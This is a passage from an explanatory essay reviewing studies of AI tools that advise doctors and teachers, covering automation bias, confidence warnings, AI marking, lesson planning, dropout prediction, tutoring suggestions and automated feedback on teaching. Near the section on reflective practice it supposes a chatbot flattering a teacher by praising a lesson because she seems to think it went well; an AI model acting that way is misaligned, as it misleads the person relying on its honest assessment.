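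Teachers can also get round a forcing design. If a tired teacher has to type a plan before the referral form will open, she can type "wait" and carry on. The school would have to look at what teachers write, and how long they spend on it, to know whether they are thinking.

### Advice that arrives during a conversation

A doctor talking to a patient, or a teacher talking to a parent, has no separate moment to form a first opinion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a tool that listens to a consultation and keeps updating a list of likely diagnoses, with questions to ask and examinations to carry out. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using 40 deliberately difficult cases. The doctors could see the tool in 140 consultations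 and had no outside help in the other 120.

Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it. The doctor's first choice was right in 57.0% of consultations with the tool and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the tool took about 35 seconds (10.7%) longer.

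The tool's main suggestion was wrong in more than a third of consultations. When doctors could see the wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 cases (57%). The tool also ran in the background of unassisted consultations, and doctors who could not see its wrong suggestion still made the same diagnosis in 19 of 47 cases (40%). Most studies of automation bias lack this baseline. It shows that doctors would have made many of the shared mistakes anyway, because the cases a model gets wrong are also hard for people. The 17-point difference is the best estimate of overreliance, with an interval from −3 to 37 points.

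With the tool, doctors' accuracy rose by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell by eight in the easiest quarter. The real differences are probably smaller, because Cusacovich and colleagues judged how easy a case was by whether doctors without the tool got it right, and each case had only about three such doctors. When all of them were right, accuracy with the tool could only match theirs or fall below it. When they were wrong through bad luck, the case looked hard and accuracy seemed to improve with the tool. The results therefore don't establish that doctors should switch the tool off for simple cases. The research team included the tool's maker, Medsys AI.

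Live advice changes which questions the professional asks next, as well as the final answer. If a screen shows the teacher "possible dyslexia" five minutes into a meeting with the boy's parents, she will probably ask about spelling and about relatives who struggled to read, and may never get to the flu. What she learns afterwards depends partly on the suggestion. A prompt such as "ask about eyesight, sleep and recent illness" would widen her search and carry less of this risk.

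*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool designed to interrupt clinicians only when it finds a material risk. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, the clinician decides first, and the tool reviews the patient's record at each major decision. A moderate concern triggers a yellow bell that the clinician may ignore, and a safety-critical one triggers a red message that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. This design risks omission errors, because users can take the lack of an alert as approval. If the teacher records "no referral" and no bell appears, she may feel reassured, even though the model may have had no record that the boy guesses at long words.

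### Warnings from other machines

A warning can show people where to focus. Qazi and colleagues' first trial found that errors planted in ChatGPT's advice lowered doctors' scores. Their second, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. Seventy-two doctors worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations, while the others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The second group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

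According to the trial's registry entry, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

The doctors may have improved because a red light sent them back to the patient's symptoms and test results, where they found the error themselves. Or they may have learned that red meant wrong and rejected the advice without checking it, deferring to a second machine instead of the first. Blinded reviewers scored the whole answer, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis, so a doctor who only rejected the recommendation would not have earned full marks. But that doctor would probably still have scored higher than one who accepted it, and the trial therefore can't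 separate these explanations.

An experiment could test whether doctors had regained their own judgement or come to rely on the light by deliberately showing a green light on a few flawed recommendations. Doctors who had regained their judgement would catch about as many of those errors as doctors with no light, while doctors who relied on the light would catch fewer.

The light may work less well outside the trial, for two reasons. The errors were inserted deliberately, so GPT-5.1 was rating text that it might never have produced itself. In ordinary use it would be rating its own mistakes, and the other two models may share some of them because they learned from much of the same text. Averaging also hides disagreement between the models. If two models are 98% and 97% confident and the third is only 60%, the average is 85%, and with a baseline of 80% the doctor sees an orange light.

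How often the recommendations are wrong matters too. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights are justified. If only one in ten is wrong, 100 cases produce eight justified red lights and nine false alarms. People soon stop checking when more than half of the red lights are false alarms.

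Still, a second machine to follow is worth having if it is reliable. A patient benefits whether the doctor avoids an error by thinking or by obeying a red light. The doctor's own reasoning matters when the light fails or when someone asks for an explanation. If the teacher's screen shows a red light beside a recommendation to refer a pupil, she knows that three models flagged it as doubtful but not why, so she can't explain the doubts to the parents. The software could just as easily display "The file records a two-week absence before the January test", which would send her to the right page of the file.

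### Reasons a person can check

Explanations often make people more willing to accept wrong AI advice instead of helping them catch the errors. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues on judging tutors' praise, written reasons raised the error rate when the AI was wrong. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict made no notable difference, and wrong suggestions misled people in every format. *AI Watchdog* cites a set of five experiments with 731 people that helps explain why results are mixed. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch.

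Spitzer and colleagues compared formats by asking 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

| What the radiologist saw | Accuracy of the AI alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
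| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the top diagnosis | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the justification was itself correct. For the list, following the advice means giving the first diagnosis listed.

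The result for the list is surprising, because medical schools teach doctors to consider several diagnoses so that they don't fix on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so the doctor picks from it and stops thinking of others. Step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, gives the doctor claims she can check against the image, such as that a lesion has a smooth edge.

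But part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. The AI was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned in steps, and on 13 when it put a diagnosis at the top of a list. The figures for following wrong advice also come from different cases, about four for the reasoning and seven for the list, and some of the seven might have fooled radiologists anyway. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all were wrong, radiologists did as well with the list (96%) as with the reasoning (94%). The researchers argue that this leaves out the cases in which format matters most, and another of their analyses, which adjusted for the AI's accuracy, still favoured the reasoning. The evidence for step-by-step reasoning is encouraging but depends on a few cases.

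Another limit Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge is that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. A professional can still check those reasons as claims, but sound-looking steps don't prove that the conclusion came from them.

In the reading referral, the wording of the explanation affects whether the teacher can catch an error. If the explanation is "His profile is consistent with a decoding difficulty", she can't check it without assessing him herself. If it is "He fell nine points between September and January, and there was no long absence in that period", she can compare both claims with the file in under a minute and see that the second is false.

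### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, thinks that AI systems should usually not make recommendations, even with explanations. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes his alternative, "evaluative AI". The system may filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the person decides which hypotheses to explore and when. For each one, they can ask for the evidence for and against it, or for the evidence that favours it over a rival.

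*The Socratic PAUSE* suggests that AI may strengthen people's evaluation when it organises evidence for them to inspect, but may leave them little to judge when it supplies a conclusion with its apparent justification.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system on a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

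A positive weight counts for the hypothesis and a negative one against it. Suppose the teacher asks whether the boy has a lasting reading difficulty, and a nine-point fall occurs in 30% of children with such a difficulty and 10% of those without. The weight of the fall is the natural logarithm of 30/10, or +1.1. If 40% of children with a difficulty and 80% of those without can retell a story well, the weight of a good retelling is log 0.5, or −0.7. The teacher would see one bar pointing towards the hypothesis and a shorter one pointing away.

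In their experiments, people who used this system made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received recommendations or only explanations. They also rejected good evidence slightly more often than those who received recommendations. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested showing evidence for and against each option only on request. It found no significant improvement in decisions, and participants made little use of the evidence. This low use is a serious problem because the approach depends on people asking for evidence.

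Displaying evidence can also come close to making a recommendation. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their weights add up to +0.4, which multiplies the odds of a reading difficulty by 1.5. If one in five children like him has such a difficulty, his chance rises from 20% to 27%. A screen that shows this total comes close to giving her the answer, while one that shows only the two bars leaves her to combine them, which people do badly. A tidy display of evidence can also look complete when it isn't, just as a list of five diagnoses can. The flu, for example, has no bar unless someone has entered it.

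### Questions in place of answers

An AI can also present information as a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Some had no help, some read an AI's explanation of why the statement was or wasn't valid, and some read the same kind of information phrased as a question. People who got questions recognised flawed statements significantly better than people with no help, and better than people who got explanations, even though the explanations were always correct.

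That last comparison is surprising because the explanations were always correct. Having to answer a question probably made people work through the flaw instead of reading past it. But the AI behind the questions was always correct too, so every question pointed people towards a real flaw or a sound argument. A question based on a wrong conclusion might mislead people as much as a wrong explanation, or more, because they would feel they had reached the answer themselves. A logical flaw is also there in the text for the reader to find, whereas the AI may not have the decisive fact about a pupil.

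For the reading referral, the model could ask, "If a child's score falls after two weeks of illness, does it follow that he has a reading difficulty?" This question steers her towards waiting, so it helps only if waiting is right. The model could instead ask, "What would you expect to see by March if you were right, and what if you were wrong?" This question is useful either way because it doesn't steer her towards an answer, though it demands more of her. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of conversational advice, reports similarly mixed findings from research on longer exchanges. Talking with an AI can help people rely on it more appropriately than a fixed explanation does, but it can also persuade them when the AI is wrong.

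*Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) gives some idea of how to build an AI that questions people's reasoning. It describes an assistant for pupils discussing climate change, which was instructed to ask for evidence and justification, raise viewpoints and counter-arguments that a pupil had missed, prompt comparison of the options against stated criteria, and never make the decision. Pupils first had a short briefing on why a fluent answer isn't necessarily correct. The researchers also logged how many times each pupil checked one of the AI's claims against the sources provided. A school could similarly log how often a question from its AI referral tool leads a teacher to recheck the child's file.

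## AI tools for teachers and the decisions they leave to the teacher

Most AI tools that schools now use produce something a teacher would otherwise have made herself, such as a lesson plan, a mark or a reply to a confused pupil. The decisions left to her differ from one use to the next.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | What the teacher still decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lesson planning | Year group, subject and topic | A learning objective, activities, quiz questions | Whether the plan suits this class, and what to change |
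| Marking | Pupils' work, often with a rubric | A mark and written comments | The final mark, and what to tell the pupil |
| Early warning | School records | A score for the risk of dropping out | Whether to act, and how |
| Live tutoring | A pupil's mistake and the chat so far | Several possible replies | Which reply to send, if any |

### Planning lessons

*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 259 science teachers in 68 English schools. The researchers randomly assigned each school to one of two groups. Teachers in one group prepared lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds with ChatGPT and an online guide to using it, and teachers in the other group used no generative AI for those lessons. In the second half of the ten-week trial, the ChatGPT group spent 56 minutes a week on this preparation, 31% less than the other group's 81.5 minutes. Experts who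 did not know which materials came from which group found no evidence of a difference in quality. Teachers mostly used ChatGPT for one or two parts of a lesson, such as quiz questions or ideas for activities.

The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that pays for trials in schools, co-funded that study and then commissioned one on Aila, a free lesson assistant from Oak National Academy. A teacher picks a year group, subject and topic. Aila proposes an objective from the National Curriculum and some activities, and the teacher refines the plan with or without Aila's help. The foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* (2026) describes a trial with 464 primary teachers in 108 schools. Over ten weeks in autumn 2025, teachers with Aila spent about 2.5 hours a week on preparation, and teachers without it spent 3.3 hours. Teachers without Aila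 could use any other AI tool, so the trial probably understates how much time Aila saves compared with using no AI.

*Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend planning lessons?*, the Education Endowment Foundation's results page for the project, reports that teachers used Aila for only about 7% of their lessons in an average week yet saved 24% of their preparation time. Even if Aila had eliminated all the work on those lessons, they could account for the whole saving only if they normally took more than three times as long as average to prepare. They may well have, since Aila is meant for planning from scratch and teachers can often adapt an old plan instead. But the teachers recorded their own hours in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in, so their expectations may have inflated the saving. Those who used Aila more did save more time, which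 supports the first explanation, although the keenest users may have differed from the others in other ways.

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, 2026) reports an experiment that measured what pupils learned, which neither English trial did. It involved 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of private schools in Turkey. Randomly chosen teachers received a ChatGPT-based assistant customised to the Turkish curriculum and used it for ten weeks, mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their pupils found the classes less enjoyable, less interesting and less important than other pupils did, and were less motivated by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 46th. Exam results did not change on average, but they fell among pupils whose teachers had been getting weaker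 results before the experiment.

Nobody knows why student engagement dropped when teachers relied on AI. The researchers did not watch lessons or read the materials, and teachers in the comparison group were free to use other AI tools. In FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat the AI's output as a first draft and weaker ones hand it out unchanged. If he is right, the most important decision in planning is whether to rewrite the draft, and a tired teacher can leave it as it is without noticing that she has made a choice.

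This doesn't contradict the English results, in which new teachers and those unsure of their subject gained most from Aila. A new teacher isn't necessarily a weak one, and a teacher can save time and still teach a duller lesson. Together, the findings mean that a school can't take saved hours as evidence that pupils are better off. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes a study in English colleges from February 2027 that may help a little, because it will include lesson observations, though its main measures are again planning time and the quality of materials.

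### Tools that teachers configure

Some tools ask the teacher to write the AI's instructions. Liu (2026), in *AI-Powered K-12 Instruction*, studied a feature that lets a teacher set up a chatbot for her pupils. The teacher writes an opening message for the pupils and hidden instructions that set the chatbot's role and limits. For example, it might play a character from a novel and refuse to give direct answers. The teacher therefore makes the main teaching decisions before the lesson starts. Liu found that the instructions carried teachers' intentions into pupils' conversations. When pupils strayed, they mostly went off topic or fished for answers, and rarely abandoned the task altogether.

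Liu also analysed 13,071 conversations between school educators and an AI. Teachers rarely got what they needed from one request, and refining the output took much more judgement than pasting in a first draft would have. They asked for ideas, added details about the class, corrected mistakes, checked the result and had it reformatted until they could use it.

A third study by Liu is less encouraging. The software offered teachers clickable suggestions for what to ask next. Teachers clicked only a small share of them, and they preferred suggestions for something ready to use, such as a worksheet, to those that prompted reflection. Clicks measure what appeals to a busy person at that moment, and a reflective question might be more useful to the few who choose it. But a company that uses click counts to improve its product will tend to remove the reflective suggestions.

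### How far AI marks agree with human ones

AI marking is harder for a teacher to check, because she has to decide whether a plausible mark is the right one. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had marked for students' degrees. They tried 27 versions of the marking instructions on a fifth of the assignments, chose the best version for each model and compared the models' marks with the human marks on the rest.

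Their main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones:

kappa = 1 − (squared disagreement between the two sets of marks ÷ squared disagreement if the marks were paired at random)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The best method scored 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. The squared disagreement at Manchester Metropolitan was still about two-thirds of what assigning the same marks at random would have produced. No model was best at all three universities. GPT-5.4 agreed most closely with the markers at Cambridge and least closely at Manchester Metropolitan.

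Human markers also disagree with each other. In earlier studies of comparable work, correlations between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, and GPT-5.4's rank correlation of 0.67 at Cambridge falls within that range. At the other two universities, the models' correlations were near the bottom of the range or below it. Each assignment had only one agreed human mark, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement came from the models and how much from inconsistent human marking.

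All three models also pushed marks towards the middle, giving the weakest work too much and the strongest too little. An essay that deserves 74, a first-class mark in Britain, might get 67 and drop a class, while one that deserves 44 might get 53. Combining several models is a common remedy for unreliable marks, and it works when their mistakes are unrelated, as two human markers' mistakes often are. But if all three models take seven marks off the best essay, their average is also seven marks too low. Corsi and colleagues found that combining the models did not reliably improve accuracy.

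The test dates from March 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. A school would still have to test a new model on its own pupils' work, because good agreement at one university did not predict good agreement at another.

### What teachers changed in a classroom pilot

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 19 teachers in Washington state who used an AI marking platform with 33 classes. The software could write a rubric, score the work and draft comments, and the teacher could change all of it before returning the work. In half of the classroom records, the AI had scored more than 92% of the work handed in.

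Thirteen teachers filled in a survey. More than 60% used the AI's rubrics, mostly with minor changes, and none reported making major ones. That may mean that the rubrics were good, or that the AI's first draft had already settled what the teachers thought a rubric should contain. 57% found the AI's comments clear and useful, 24% found them vague or unhelpful, and 18% found them incorrect or misleading. With 13 teachers, 18% is two or three people, too few to estimate how often the software is wrong.

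The teachers trusted the comments more than the scores. One had set an assessment worth ten points, but the software marked some pupils out of 20. Others saw it take points off for things their rubrics didn't mention. Some pupils in an English class asked their teacher why such positive comments came with such a low score. Still, the same teacher said her classes loved getting feedback quickly, because she usually needed two to three weeks to return their writing.

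One sensible division of the work would be for the AI to draft comments and the teacher to decide the mark. Tian and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which 11- and 12-year-olds who received comments without grades were more motivated and did better than those who received only grades. Teachers in the pilot also found the AI most useful for drafting comments.

### Marking first, sampling and writing the rubric

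A school that does want AI marks can have the teacher mark each script before she sees the AI's figure, so that her opinion doesn't start from it. This is an obvious precaution after the Greek experiment, in which teachers corrected only about half of the error in a wrong mark. The AI then acts as a second marker, and the teacher looks again at any script on which they differ by more than, say, five marks out of 100. This improves the marking but saves no time, so it makes most sense for exams and final coursework.

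For ordinary classwork, a teacher could mark a sample without seeing the AI's marks. Suppose she has 30 essays and the AI has marked three of them badly wrong. If she marks six at random, she has about an even chance of including at least one of those three (1 − 24/30 × 23/29 × 22/28 = 0.50). At eight minutes an essay, that takes 48 minutes, compared with four hours for the whole set. She could improve her chances by adding the essays the AI marked highest and lowest, since Corsi and colleagues found the models least reliable with very strong and very weak work. She would still need some random essays, in case the AI had given an excellent essay a middling mark.

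In the third design, the teacher writes the rubric and the AI applies it. She makes the most important judgement, what counts as good work, once for the whole class. But the AI may not mark best with her rubric. Corsi and colleagues tested each model with no rubric, a shortened one and the university's full one, and no model did best with the full rubric. Claude and Gemini did best with no rubric, provided that they were told how common each grade had been. The differences may have been small. Even so, a teacher shouldn't assume that an AI mark reflects her rubric just because she supplied one. She can test this by changing a criterion and seeing whether the marks change.

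### Predicting who will drop out

Early warning systems leave more to the teacher than marking tools do, sometimes with too little help. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave schools a risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9 (roughly ages 11 to 15), calculated from more than 40 pieces of information about each pupil. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no firm guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record how schools responded.

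Perdomo and colleagues evaluated the system in 2023 using nearly a decade of data. The scores sorted pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. The system may have raised the graduation rate by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

Accurate predictions of which pupils will leave school can make little difference to how many do. In a hypothetical school, software flags 60 pupils, 30 of whom would leave without help. If the school does nothing with the list, all 30 leave. If it gives each flagged pupil a mentor, and mentoring keeps one in five of the 30, six stay. A better model that flagged 36 future leavers would raise that to about seven, while doubling the effectiveness of the mentoring would raise it to 12. A school that already has a reasonable list usually has more to gain from better mentoring than from better predictions.

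A score also leaves out what a teacher needs to choose the right help. Two pupils can have the same score even though one is missing school to look after his mother and the other because of bullying. Perdomo and colleagues argue that schools may not need individual scores, since directing help to the schools and districts with the most dropouts could work about as well. That seems right where dropping out is concentrated in a few schools, but it would do less for a pupil in difficulty at a school where nearly everyone graduates.

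### Suggesting replies to a tutor

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a tool of the same name, which suggests replies to human tutors within seconds during live maths tutoring by text chat. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button, and the software strips out names and drafts three replies. The drafts follow strategies that the researchers drew from experienced teachers thinking aloud about pupils' errors. The tutor can edit a draft, ask for another, choose a different strategy from a list or ignore the suggestions, and the pupil sees only what the tutor sends.

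The researchers randomly gave 388 of 783 tutors access to the tool for about seven weeks in spring 2024. The tutors taught 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 from schools with many low-income families. Pupils had to pass a short test, an "exit ticket", before moving on to the next lesson, and those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. For pupils of the lowest-rated third of tutors, the gain was about nine points. If each third taught a similar number of sessions, the average gain for the other two-thirds was about 1.5 points. Tutors with the tool asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year.

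The result is impressive given how little tutors used the tool. They clicked on it about once per session on average (a little over 2,000 clicks in 2,014 sessions), and some of those clicks only switched from one strategy to another. Tutors may have reused good phrases from earlier sessions without using the tool again. They also received extra training in the tool, which may have helped by itself, though the researchers think any such effect was small.

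Passing an exit ticket, a short test at the end of a lesson, is also easier than remembering the maths at the end of the year. The researchers had planned to use end-of-year test scores as their main outcome, but pupils moved between tutors with and without the tool, so they used exit tickets instead. They estimate that a full year with the tool might raise end-of-year scores by 0.024 standard deviations, which is tiny.

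Pupils of weaker tutors gained when the tutors used Tutor CoPilot, while pupils of weaker teachers in Turkey did worse. One possible reason is that the tutors could see the pupil's mistake on the screen and tell from the next message whether their reply had helped, whereas a teacher who generates a worksheet doesn't find out whether it works until the lesson. Another is that Tutor CoPilot's suggestions imitated experienced teachers. These explanations are guesses, because the tutors also had a narrower task and nobody has compared the two kinds of tool directly.

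### What teachers hand over

In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, published an analysis of how university staff use AI on their own, rather than in trials where researchers supply the tool. It used software to sort about 74,000 anonymised conversations from May and June of that year into augmentation, where the AI works with the user on a task, and automation, where the AI does the task directly.

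Most conversations (57%) were about developing courses and materials, and 7% were about assessing students. The balance between the two kinds depended on the task.

| Task | Share that was automation |
| --- | --- |
| Finances and fundraising | 65.0% |
| Student records and evaluating performance | 48.9% |
| Admissions and enrolment | 44.7% |
| Advising students | 32.5% |
| Writing grant proposals | 30.0% |
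| Teaching and classroom materials | 22.6% |

Anthropic said the figure for grading was concerning because the 22 academics it surveyed at Northeastern University thought grading was the task AI did worst. One wanted students to use AI as "a thought partner, not a thought substitute".

The figures don't show who made the final decision. A lecturer may ask for a mark in one message, then read the essay closely and ignore the reply, or discuss an essay over ten messages and then copy the AI's mark. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how far the AI's output affected final grades. It also studied only its own product, left out school teachers and probably over-represented enthusiasts. The conversations Liu studied come from schools and show teachers reworking what the AI gave them, but Liu did not sort them by Anthropic's two categories, so the numbers aren't comparable.

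### Cukurova's levels of teaming

Mutlu Cukurova, who studies learning and AI at University College London, has proposed a finer scale than the simple split between automation and augmentation. In *A Conceptual Framework for Teacher-AI Teaming in Education*, Cukurova describes five levels at which a teacher and an AI can work together. The marking examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Who is in control | What the teacher does | An example in marking |
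| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional | The AI leads | Lets its output through or stops it | She reads the AI's comments and clicks "send" |
| Situational | The AI detects, the teacher interprets | Adds what she knows of the context | The software reports that half the class misread question 3, and she works out why |
| Operational | Shared, but the teacher directs | Sets the rules the system follows | She writes the rubric and the AI applies it |
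| Praxical | Each adjusts to the other | Edits the output and learns from her own edits | The AI's comments grow gentler after she has softened ten of them, and she notices how often she does it |
| Synergistic | They negotiate, and neither decides alone | Defends and revises her reasoning | The AI objects to her mark and cites the pupil's earlier work, and they argue it out |

Cukurova's five levels measure how much the teacher contributes and might learn, whereas Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's ten levels of automation measure how much a machine may do without a person's approval. A tool that recommends a mark and waits for approval could sit at any of Cukurova's levels, depending on whether the teacher wrote the rubric, whether the software adapts to her edits and whether it offers counterarguments. His scale can therefore help a school decide what to ask of a supplier.

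A higher level on the scale isn't necessarily better. No trial has compared the levels, and Cukurova says that synergistic systems hardly exist for teachers yet. Tutor CoPilot has some of the best evidence on pupils' results, yet it mostly offers drafts for a tutor to accept or reject, which looks closer to the bottom of the scale than the top. The fifth level also has an accountability problem, because the teacher would have to answer to parents for decisions that neither the teacher nor the AI could make alone. A thinking partner can push back as hard as Cukurova wants without sharing the authority to decide, just as a colleague can object to a mark but can't change it.

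Cukurova's OECD chapter of the same title places these levels within a broader contrast between AI that replaces what teachers do and AI that complements or augments their competence. The slides add that most current use is replacement, which can leave teachers' competence flat or declining. They cite Roy and colleagues' trial, but it measured time and the quality of materials, not teachers' competence. Cukurova doesn't dismiss replacement, though. In a school with no physics teacher, an AI physics tutor doesn't take decisions away from a teacher, and the chapter cites a UNESCO estimate that the world will need 44 million more teachers by 2030, 15 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

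### What a school has to provide

Even a well-designed tool leaves the teacher to find errors, and she can do that only if the school gives her time. Sungu says that when he uses AI for his own university teaching, the first output "just looks great", and he then spends as long improving it as he would have spent without AI. A primary teacher who saves 49 minutes a week with Aila can use some of that time to check and adapt the plans, but not if the head teacher has already given her another duty to fill it. Checking the marks on 30 essays takes an hour and a half at three minutes each, so a school that buys marking software to save four hours should expect to save only two and a half.

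Teachers need to be free to overrule an AI tool or not use it at all. In 2023 the US Department of Education called for keeping "humans in the loop" and, as Education Week (2023) reported, wanted educators to be able to disregard an AI's conclusions. Based on the Aila trial, the Education Endowment Foundation suggests that planning tools help most when teachers can use them when they need them. The trial didn't compare voluntary with compulsory use, so this is an interpretation, but a plausible one given how differently the teachers used Aila.

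Teachers' unions also want a say before AI tools are bought. In a joint statement, the Scottish teachers' union EIS (2026) and eight others called on governments, employers and technology companies to involve educators at every stage of adopting AI. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) similarly recommends that governments support tools designed for education and developed with teachers, rather than rely on general-purpose chatbots. Both positions fit the evidence from Tutor CoPilot, whose suggestions came from experienced teachers. Neither helps a teacher who uses an ordinary chatbot at home that no school bought or consulted her about.

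Pupils need a way to challenge a result. The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply to companies and schools, but they do not alone guarantee that an essay will be marked again. A school can promise this itself. It should tell pupils when an AI has proposed a mark. If a pupil challenges the result, a second teacher should re-mark the work without seeing the AI's mark or the first teacher's, so that neither influences the new mark.

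Many schools have no written policy on AI use. The Education Policy Institute's *How can we empower teachers to use AI without undermining their professionalism* (2026) estimates, from a government survey for 2024 to 2025, that two-fifths of teachers in England use AI for tasks including written feedback and marking. In a National Education Union survey in February 2026, only half of teachers said their school had a policy on how staff and pupils may use it. Some of the others may have had a policy they didn't know about, but that would do little to help a pupil find out whether a person chose her mark.

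## Reflecting on practice with an AI that can disagree

Besides planning and marking, AI tools can help a teacher look back on a lesson she has already taught, which Schön called reflection-on-action. Most teachers get little help with this. Only about 40% of American schools have a maths or reading coach, an experienced colleague who watches lessons and discusses them with the teacher. *AI-enhanced coaching* (Hill, Malamut and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of coaching at more than $3,000 a year for each teacher. Software can listen to every lesson for far less, and a chatbot will discuss one at any hour. But the chatbot may tell the teacher that a lesson went well because she seems to think so.

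### How software listens to a lesson

*Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers’ Uptake of Student Ideas?* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called M-Powering Teachers. It looks for "uptake", when a teacher builds on something a student has said.

The software records an online class. A speech recognition service transcribes the recording for about a dollar an hour, removes names and labels the speakers "Teacher", "Student 1" and so on. A language model then compares each student's remark with what the teacher says next. The researchers trained this model to tell real pairs of remarks from random ones. If a student says "I added 30 to 70", the reply "Okay" scores low because it could follow almost anything, while "Where did the 70 come from?" scores high because it fits only that remark. The software counts any reply that scores above 0.8 as uptake.

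Two to four days later, the teacher can open a private page that shows how often she took up students' ideas, how much of the time she talked, and some good examples from her own transcript. The page also has a box where she can write down what she will try next, and a note saying that nobody will use the figures to evaluate her.

The counts are rough. Human raters confirmed about 62% of the replies that the software counted as uptake, which is roughly how often the raters agreed with each other. A later tool that looked for probing questions was correct for about 80% of the questions it flagged, but it found only 55% of the probing questions in the transcripts. Classrooms are also noisy, and in that tool's trial the software transcribed only 41% of what pupils said. A teacher shouldn't read much into the count for one lesson. The errors matter less in a randomised trial, because they should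 affect both groups about equally.

### What the trials changed

Dorottya Demszky, a computational linguist at Stanford University, has tested this kind of feedback in several settings. The 2023 trial took place in a free online programming course with 1,136 volunteer instructors. Demszky, Liu and colleagues then studied 224 maths and science teachers in ordinary Utah schools (*Automated Feedback Improves Teachers’ Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms*). Demszky, Hicke and colleagues (2026) studied 1,030 volunteers, most of them high school students, who tutored small groups online for the maths part of the SAT, an American university entrance test (*Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning*).

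| Setting | What rose | What did not change significantly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online programming course | Uptake, by 7% | Instructors' share of the talk, repetition of students' words |
| Utah classrooms | Probing questions, by 20% | Pupils' share of the talk, pupils' reasoning, uptake |
| SAT tutoring | Questions that invite learners' ideas, by 8%; uptake, by 9%; learners' reasoning, by 15% | Tutors' share of the talk, practice test scores, learners' ratings |

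Reports of the programming trial usually say that uptake rose by 13%. Every instructor could reach the feedback page through an obscure link, but only half were emailed a weekly reminder to look. The reminder raised the share who opened the page at least once from about 18% to 71%, and raised uptake by 0.60 instances an hour, or 7%. If the email worked only by getting people to open the page, its effect on those who opened it because of the email is 0.60 divided by the increase in the share who opened it (0.536), or about 1.1 instances an hour, which is 13%. A school that offers such a tool to everyone should expect an increase nearer to 7%, since some teachers will never look.

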